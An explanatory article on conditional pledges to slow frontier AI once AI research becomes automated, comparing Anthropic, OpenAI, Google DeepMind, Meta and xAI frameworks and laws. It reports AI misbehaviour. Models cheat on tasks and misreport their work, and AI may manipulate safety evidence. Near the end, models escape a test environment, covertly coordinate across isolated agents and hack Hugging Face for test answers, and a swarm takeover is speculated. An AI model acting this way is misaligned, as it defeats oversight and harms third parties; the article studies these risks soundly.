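# Conditional commitments to slow frontier AI once AI research becomes automated

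## What a conditional pledge to slow AI is

A conditional pledge to slow AI is a promise by a company or government to slow or stop the development of more capable AI models if a stated condition is met. The condition here is automated AI research, meaning that AI systems do some defined share of the engineering and research that produces better AI systems. The companies that could make this pledge are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments could make pledges themselves or enforce those that companies make.

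The idea became prominent in 2026. That July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They see "a real risk" that capabilities will outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories wanted the option to slow down. A conditional pledge goes further by specifying in advance when its maker must do so.

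### The four parts of a pledge

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Add the thing promised, and a pledge has four parts: a trigger, an obligation, a release condition and an adjudicator. An invented example shows how much hangs on each. Suppose a developer publishes this:

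> Once our AI systems complete 90% of the research projects we start in a quarter, with humans choosing only the goal, we will not let any newly trained model work on its successors. We will lift this rule when six months have passed and our monitoring catches at least 95% of the acts of sabotage that testers plant in our research systems. An outside auditor with access to our internal records will decide when each set of conditions has been met.

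- The trigger is the nine-in-ten rule. It looks precise, but the developer chooses what counts as a project, and a manager who keeps a human on every fifth project can hold the figure at 80% for as long as that suits the company.
- The obligation is to keep new models out of the research. This is narrower than it sounds: the models already at work carry on, and nothing stops the developer from training a much larger one in the meantime.
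- The release condition has two halves, a date and a test. With the date alone, the rule would lapse whether or not anything had become safer. With the test alone, it could last for ever if nobody works out how to pass.
- The adjudicator is the auditor. Strike out the last sentence and the developer judges its own case, at the moment when an honest answer costs it most.

As written, the pledge is unilateral, meaning that it binds the developer whatever its rivals do. Adding "provided that our two closest competitors do the same" would make it reciprocal. The pledge would then be less burdensome to keep but also easier to escape, since one company's refusal would release all the others.

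### Pauses and safeguard thresholds

An unconditional pause has no trigger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), speaking for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible so that governments can use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei adds in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that it is possible to build AI safely. This is technically a conditional pledge, but a thin one, because the trigger is a belief, Anthropic itself judges whether the trigger has been met, and there is no stated condition for resuming.

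Someone can favour a conditional pledge and still think an immediate pause would be better. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, edited its early proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), to make this clear after some readers worried that it made conditional pauses sound like a good substitute for an immediate, global and reliable pause. METR also noted that its staff held varying views on pauses.

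A safeguard threshold requires a developer to have protective measures in place, whereas a pledge to slow requires the slowing itself. Most developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that link levels of capability to protective measures, follow the pattern set out in Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs time to get them ready. For instance, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must first make sure that customers cannot easily get such help from it. A developer that prepared well might never have to delay.

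The difference between a safeguard threshold and a pledge to stop is less clear when nobody knows which safeguards would be enough. According to METR's 2023 proposal, automated AI research is such a case, because adequate protection might require major advances in the basic science of AI safety, and a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely until they are made. For this trigger, a safeguard threshold taken literally could therefore amount to a pledge to stop.

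### Why automated AI research is the trigger

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six capabilities that might justify commitments in advance. Five concern particular dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and mass persuasion. The sixth is AI that can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or that by any mechanism speeds up AI progress dramatically compared with 2022–2024. It is included largely because it could lead to the other five in quick succession, leaving little time to prepare for any of them.

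The reason is a feedback loop in which better models make a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better models still. Favaro and Clark call the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, full recursive self-improvement. The most careful recent account is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist. They concentrate on software because an improved model can be put to work on research almost at once, while better chips have to be manufactured first. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the companies now employ.

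Whether such a workforce would make progress accelerate depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times the effective AI workforce doubles when the total research done doubles once. If r is below 1, each round of improvement yields less than the one before and progress slows. If r is 1, the pace holds steady, and if r is above 1, progress speeds up for as long as r stays there. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 from work by Ho and Whitfill on three subfields of AI. If those values held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Both conditions are very uncertain, and the estimates rest on little historical data.

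Safety work could fall behind once AI research is automated. Some defences require physical work. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, as Chan and colleagues point out, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and inject the vaccine. Oversight also suffers, because researchers who no longer do the research lose the chance to notice faults and, in time, the skill to notice them. A model with aims its developers never intended could also tamper with the training of its successors.

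Human deliberation does not speed up when AI research does. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Making a pledge beforehand is one way to do some of the deliberating while there is still time.

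### Reasons to doubt the loop

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and automating the researchers does not supply the computing power those experiments need. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu suggesting that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must, because small experiments already predict a good deal about large models but may miss what matters at the frontier.

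Time is a separate constraint, because a frontier training run can take three months or more and adding researchers does not shorten it. Developers can partly get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though it is unclear how much this can help. Training data may also run short, except in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

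Research judgement means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Favaro and Clark concede that Claude still lagged well behind people at this in mid-2026. But they argue that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They also suggest that judgement may be one more skill that models acquire late.

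Even so, the work that still needed people would limit the loop. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up cap the speed of the whole. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most twice as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, the limit would be ten times as fast, and at 99% it would be a hundred times. Anthropic has already met a mild version of this, with human review of code becoming a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. The objection seems to be more about how fast the loop would run than whether it would run at all. It also helps explain why a trigger would be set at a high share of automation, where the last few percentage points make a large difference to the speed of research.

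The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, raises a less dramatic possibility, that full automation might only keep AI progress on its existing trend. If each advance takes more research than the one before, a vast automated workforce could be needed just to maintain the current pace.

These doubts affect how a trigger should be worded. Karnofsky's sixth capability has two alternative tests. The first is met when AI can do the researchers' jobs, even if progress has not sped up, so if the sceptics are right, it would impose a slowdown for little benefit. The second is met only when progress accelerates, so it would not impose a slowdown if the loop never starts. But it may be met late, when the loop is already running and the time the pledge was supposed to save has gone.

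### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general scheme in September 2023. It said a responsible scaling policy should have five components: limits (the dangerous capabilities to watch for), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. These include all four parts of a pledge in some form, with the limits serving as the trigger and the response including a pause. Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic says that perhaps the policy's most notable feature is the commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company cannot keep up with its own safety procedures.

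The phrase "if-then commitments" comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). They wanted companies to make such commitments to cover the period before regulation was ready, and governments to adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones.

The fullest account of the idea is Karnofsky's 2024 essay on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea. (He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) He argues that such commitments are attractive because people can sign them without agreeing on when a danger will arrive. Even someone who thinks it will never arrive can sign alongside someone who expects it next year, because the skeptic expects the commitment to require little more than some testing.

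### What "slowing" can mean

Slowing can mean anything from a delay of weeks to a complete halt, so people who favour it may want very different things. A mild version is a fixed waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Its effect depends on how long the development cycle already is. If a generation of models takes 360 days to build, a 90-day wait makes the cycle a quarter longer. If automated research has cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait makes it four times as long. Amodei's proposals for legislation include a measure near the mild end of the range, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as "A Speed Limit to Prevent Full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

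Under IFP's version of "pacing", experts first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. When a developer crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move computing power and staff out of that research. Those resources would go either into spreading existing AI through the economy or into work that makes further automation safer, including society's defences against misuse. IFP thought that conditions in August 2026 called for preparation, but not yet for pacing itself. Someone would also have to enforce the distinction between safety research and other research, which will be difficult because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable as well.

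Paced research in this sense could still be much faster than today's. If automation made a tenfold speed-up possible and a rule held developers to three times the present rate, they would give up most of the possible speed but still work much faster than they do now. Anyone reading a pledge to "slow" therefore needs to know whether the baseline is the pace before the trigger or the pace that automation would otherwise allow.

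A developer might go further and shut down particular automated research jobs, stop training larger models, or stop all work on capabilities until protective measures catch up, as in the indefinite pause METR had in mind. Holding back a model's public release is a common form of delay in safety frameworks, but it does little to slow automated AI research, because developers use new models internally first and an unreleased model can still help build the next one.

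### How far automation had gone by December 2026

By December 2026 the condition was partly met. AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them, and Chan and colleagues report that research staff there were handing core tasks to teams of AI systems. People still set most of the direction and had to check the work, because models sometimes cheated on a task or misreported what they had done. Full recursive self-improvement had not happened. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had estimated that AI research would be fully automated by 2028. Chan and colleagues were less definite about the date, but thought full automation within a few years was a possibility to take seriously.

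## What companies and governments have promised so far

On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment. Under Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold requires a delay only if certain facts about its competitors also hold.

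Other developers' promises are mostly weaker. OpenAI has explicitly promised to halt if AI research becomes automated, but it also decides what would end the halt. Google DeepMind promises safeguards, while automated research is not a trigger in the frameworks Meta and xAI have published. Neither California nor the European Union legally requires developers to slow down when AI research becomes automated.

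Developers revise these documents often, so the date of a text matters. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### What Anthropic owes under its policy

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's policy in force since 8 July, has two lists of measures for each capability threshold. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do itself and expects to carry out whatever others do. The second contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Before February 2026 the policy did not separate the two, and Anthropic promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable even if its rivals did nothing.

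The research threshold is met, roughly, when AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or when automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. At that point Anthropic plans to:

- complete "moonshot" research projects on security, aimed at keeping out the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from the published principles for Claude
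- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and test whether its own audits would catch a problem
- make its internal testers better at getting round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one external reviewer.

Anthropic could do everything on this list while its research accelerated. Some of the work also began well before the threshold was near. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the security projects.

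Crossing the threshold does trigger one duty. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold, and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must show a fuller version to an external reviewer and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer can criticise a decision to go ahead but cannot block it.

The industry-wide list is much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing its models will not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This covers teams backed by a leading state and malicious insiders, including the chief executive. The developer should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. It should treat its own evidence with suspicion, because AI systems may by then have done much of the analysis and could have manipulated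 it. Anthropic thinks the argument would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a US research institute, which is enough to withstand most operations by the most capable states.

If developers had to make that argument before continuing, the list would work as a conditional pledge, and probably a long one. Anthropic requires this of itself only when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at the same level can already argue that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic must also delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

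Outside those cases, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to doing so.

It is also unclear how far the November announcement activates even these clauses. They apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the research threshold. But Anthropic based its announcement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had published a system card (a technical report that accompanies a release) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. There it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the announcement is about where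 the research is heading.

Anthropic may therefore have crossed its threshold even if none of its models has. The delay clause for a company in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a forecast could trigger it, but only together with the required clear evidence about competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

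Anthropic makes these decisions internally. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

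In a roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic set a goal of producing a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company grades itself against its public roadmap goals but says they are not hard commitments.

### The 14-day waiting period

Anthropic's policy has no rule that slows research by a stated amount, but the company added one on 30 November. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period may grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

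The rule has no automation threshold. It applies to each new frontier model regardless of what rivals do, so it is closer to a standing limit than to a conditional pledge. It also ends on a set schedule, even if no one has shown that the model is safe to use, and developers can continue the research with older models in the meantime.

The effect of Anthropic's rule depends heavily on what counts as advancing the frontier. A company that improves one model in many small steps could argue that no single step is large enough to start the time period it sets. Anthropic might not read the rule that way, but a rival that copied it could.

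Amodei describes the company's recent measures as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Two days after the announcement, Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current, and that version contains no waiting period (Anthropic, 2026). Changes to the policy need the board's approval, in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic has to publish and log them. These requirements don't apply to an experiment outside the policy, so the waiting period is easier to drop.

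The same announcement covered two other delays. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next generation of models, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. Both delays have conditions for ending, which Anthropic will judge, but no published trigger required either delay. Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the pretraining delay.

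Amodei proposes that Congress require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, from every frontier developer for models "with significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could extend the period substantially, but the passage that Lifland quotes gives it no discretion to shorten the wait.

The agency would act as an outside adjudicator, which the 14-day rule does not have. It could respond without a new law if automation went faster than legislators expected. Amodei does not specify in that passage what evidence would justify lengthening the wait or shortening it again. With that discretion, the agency could turn a brief delay into something close to a pause, or it could never use the power.

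The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of the pressure on developers from investors and competitors. Anthropic had listed its shares earlier that month. One would also expect this gap from a company that thinks a long wait is worthwhile only if its rivals have to wait too. A legally required wait would slow Anthropic down but set it back much less against its rivals.

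Lifland's group has estimated the effects with its own forecasting model. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Keeping the wait at 14 days throughout would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

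These are medians from very wide distributions, and Lifland calls the assumption about incremental improvements generous. Comparing the measures is probably more useful than any of the figures. A pretraining delay happens once and lets other research continue, whereas the waiting period recurs with each new model and makes the best researcher unavailable each time.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

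The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level when it helps OpenAI's staff about as much as giving each researcher a capable engineering assistant would, and OpenAI then commits to stronger security. The higher level is fully automated AI research or a sustained several-fold speed-up. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

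On paper, this is the strongest obligation any of the five companies has attached to the trigger. It applies to development as well as release, and OpenAI does not have to establish that its rivals are behind or behaving well. However, a separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. The obligation's weak point is that OpenAI has not said what safeguards would be adequate to lift the halt, so it could last for years or only as long as it takes to write a new document. An internal safety group advises on these decisions, the company's leadership makes them, and a board committee oversees the process.

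Google DeepMind has two similar levels in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, one for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and one for AI that can fully automate a research team's work. The framework recommends tighter security against model theft at each level. It also extends safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, beyond public release to large-scale internal use, so they cover automated research. A failed safety case might well cause a delay, but Google DeepMind has not promised to slow its research once either level is reached, and its own governance bodies judge whether a safety case is good enough.

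Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. In it, Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level of risk if it cannot reduce that risk. The framework does not cover automated research, so Meta could fully automate its laboratory without triggering the promise.

The Risk Management Framework that xAI published in August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control. Its main published criterion for loss of control is that a model must lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, which a model could meet even if it did all of xAI's research.

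| Promisor and text | Owed once AI research is automated | What ends it | Who decides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (July 2026) | Security, monitoring and reporting; delay only if certain facts about rivals hold | A strong safety argument, loss of the lead, or matching rivals' safety, depending on the case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Voluntary |
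| Anthropic, waiting period (November 2026) | Each new frontier model stays out of research on its successors; no automation trigger | 14 days | Anthropic | Voluntary experiment, outside the policy |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Halt further development at the higher level | OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Tighter security and a safety case; **gap:** no duty to slow | **Gap** | Internal governance bodies | Voluntary |
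| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | **Gap:** no such trigger | **Gap** | **Gap** | Voluntary |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | **Gap:** no such trigger | **Gap** | **Gap** | Voluntary |

### How twelve frameworks scored

The weakness extends beyond these five companies. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on established risk management principles from other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

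One criterion is whether a company has a policy to pause development when it cannot achieve the safeguards it has set for itself, and to resume only once it can. The best four frameworks scored 50% on this criterion, and the other eight scored 25% or less. The study also found that companies generally fail to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company could act more or less cautiously than it has promised. The criterion covers halts for any kind of danger, so a company could earn credit for a promise about biological weapons that is unrelated to automated research. The scores are also a year old and predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, which made its commitments to delay depend on its competitors.

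### What governments have asked for

Most of these frameworks exist because of an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including all five above, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

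This was a conditional promise to stop development as well as release. But it was voluntary, it did not name automated research as a trigger, and it let each company set its own thresholds, so a company could comply by choosing a threshold it never expected to reach. Governments have since lost much of their interest in pushing for such commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes international meetings turning from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, while the US federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

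California has done the most among those states to make companies keep their promises. The main duties in its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which would clearly include using AI systems to run a laboratory.

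SB 53 does not require developers to slow down, and none of its provisions are triggered by the automation of AI research. But it can make a company's own promise enforceable. If a developer wrote in its SB 53 framework that it would halt once AI could do all its research, and then carried on, California could sue.

A company can easily get around this in two ways. It can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, or it can put the promise in a different document. Anthropic says in a footnote to its policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so whether California could enforce the policy's delay clauses seems to depend on whether Anthropic has repeated them in its compliance framework. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban might apply to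 a company that claimed to be delaying when it was not, but it would be harder to use against one that openly broke its promise.

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, using criteria they must define in advance. The code includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider when looking for such risks, but it does not set a level of automation at which work must slow.

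Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Office monitors whether signatories follow the code, including the frameworks they write under it. A promise to slow development in one of those frameworks would therefore carry some legal weight, and breaking it could bring a much larger penalty than in California. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

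The newest government document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Anthropic had already admitted embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee, and Amodei cites the Accord as advocating similar steps across the industry. Such evaluators could make a pledge to slow down easier to check, because they could see which models were doing the research, but their presence does not oblige a company to make that pledge. Two months after the Accord, Amodei was still asking Congress to require both the evaluators and the speed limit.

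## The case for promising in advance

Most arguments for pledging early are that a pledge will be harder to make later. Before AI systems can do the research, a developer gives up little by promising to slow down, and each developer can still imagine being the one that needs its rivals to keep their promises. Once research is automated, the same promise means giving up a lot, and developers have much less time to work out what it should say.

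### The cost of a promise nobody has had to keep

Karnofsky designed if-then commitments to spare developers from costly precautions against dangers that their models do not yet pose. A developer has to slow down only if the condition is met. Until then, it has to do little beyond running tests to see how close the condition is. If the condition is met, the danger should be serious enough to justify slowing down. So a company that would refuse to slow down today can still reasonably promise to slow down later if the condition is met.

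The expected cost of promising in advance depends on how likely the company is to have to slow down. Suppose a six-month slowdown would cost it $20 billion. If the company sees a one in ten chance of ever having to slow down, the promise has an expected cost of $2 billion. At nine in ten, the expected cost is $18 billion, nearly as much as slowing down now. The argument was therefore stronger in 2024, when Karnofsky made it, than it is for companies whose leaders expect full automation by 2028. The expected cost is still low for a developer far behind the frontier, though its promise is also less valuable.

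Karnofsky's other point, that people can sign without agreeing on when the danger will arrive, has held up better. But they still have to agree that automated research would be dangerous. Someone who expects it to bring mostly cures and economic growth has no reason to sign, no matter when they expect it to arrive.

### Before anyone knows who will lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a different argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. It concerns the US and China, and what happens after one of them builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human:

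1. Neither country yet knows which of them will get there first.
2. Each would rather be guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources than have a 20% chance of getting all of it.
3. Once one country has won, it no longer has an incentive to share.
4. So the time to agree on sharing is before anyone has won.

The two options in the second step give the same share on average, so the step holds only if a country values its first share of power more than its last. For example, if value rises with the square root of the share and total control is worth 1, a guaranteed 20% share is worth about 0.45 and a 20% chance of total control is worth 0.2. A country with these preferences would accept any guaranteed share above 4% rather than gamble. A leader who cared only about total dominance would take the gamble.

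MacAskill and Moorhouse add that cooperation could make the total gains much larger. A modest share of a safely managed boom might be worth more than a country could expect to get by racing to capture all the gains.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about sharing power, but their reasoning also applies to slowing down. A developer that signs a reciprocal pledge gives up the chance to pull away if it is ahead, and in return its rivals can't pull away if it is behind. This is a good trade for a company that thinks it is about as likely to be behind as ahead, and a poor one for a company that is confident of leading. Companies already have some idea of who might lead, because everyone can see which few are near the front. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that the agreement would be binding. Whether a promise can hold a company that has started to win is a separate question.

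### Work that has to start early

A developer might be willing to slow down when the time comes and still be unable to use the delay well. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligent help would necessarily shorten this by much. If automated research can go from useful to dangerous within months, the institutions have to exist before it starts. Political leaders and chief executives also tend to stay in their posts for years, so the people who will be in charge then may already be in office.

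Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Karnofsky argues that a developer that has made a pledge and expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years can work out roughly when its security must be ready and whom it has to hire. Anthropic requires a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It said that several of its teams, including security and interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting that standard in time.

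In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) applies the same thinking to governments by proposing an "intelligence explosion convention". Technical benchmarks would define a threshold in advance, and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had crossed it. The US would then pause frontier development for one month and convene countries to decide how to handle what follows. The threshold would have to be early enough that the risk was not yet catastrophic, but late enough that advanced AI could help with the deliberations.

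This proposal has all four parts of a pledge, including a fixed end. A month is very short for solving any safety problem, and short even for a conference if the delegates have to begin by arguing about the agenda. The proposal makes much more sense if governments do most of the preparation beforehand.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, published by employees on 28 July 2026, also argues that a slowdown requires preparation. It says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has yet built the means to slow the whole frontier together. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those "technical and governance tools".

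The letter is a request to make pledges workable, not a pledge itself. It contains no request for any company to slow down now, no threshold, no waiting period and no commitment from anyone's employer, so someone could sign it and then oppose every proposed slowdown.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this restraint was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who accuses the drafters of "softpedaling". Soares objects that phrases such as "security measures" make self-improving AI sound like a problem that ordinary techniques can solve.

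The signatories' public comments show how much disagreement the wording allowed:

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but expects that automated research could make it so.
- Danny Sawyer of Google fears that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
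- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries that many proposals for a slowdown would leave AI in a few hands, and that a mechanism invented in a crisis is sure to be a bad one.
- Dawn Song of Meta says that deliberate pacing may never be necessary, but that it "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis".

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thinks speaking early also helps by creating common knowledge. Each researcher may privately want the option to slow down but assume that competitors do not, and a public list of names corrects that assumption. Schulman also wants the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

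The list had grown to 1,324 names by 2 August, according to programmer Simon Willison's blog. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz relays a rough estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, so the letter is good evidence that senior people at rival companies want the option to slow down, but weaker evidence of what the other 90% or more of their colleagues want.

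### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing

Six weeks after signing the letter, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly without waiting for a future threshold. When people proposed pausing or slowing in 2023, he thought it "made little sense" because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time.

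The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so safety researchers could not learn much about those failures from them. Amodei compares studying such models to doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in these ways, which makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

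Amodei gives two reasons for thinking that a delay has become necessary as well as useful. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors. The second is an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards reduced. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. METR's investigation, summarised in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part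 in the attack. Some ran experiments that put their own scores at risk because the results might help the group.

The incident did little damage. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that current models can fail in ways worth studying, but much weaker evidence for that timetable, which depends on how fast capabilities grow and how well defenders respond.

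Amodei's change of mind supports the case for conditional pledges, even though he is no longer waiting for a condition to be met. In his view, a slowdown wastes the time it gains if it comes too early and leaves the danger in place if it comes too late. Someone who accepted this in 2023 could have promised then to slow down once models were capable enough to be worth studying, without having to support a pause that year.

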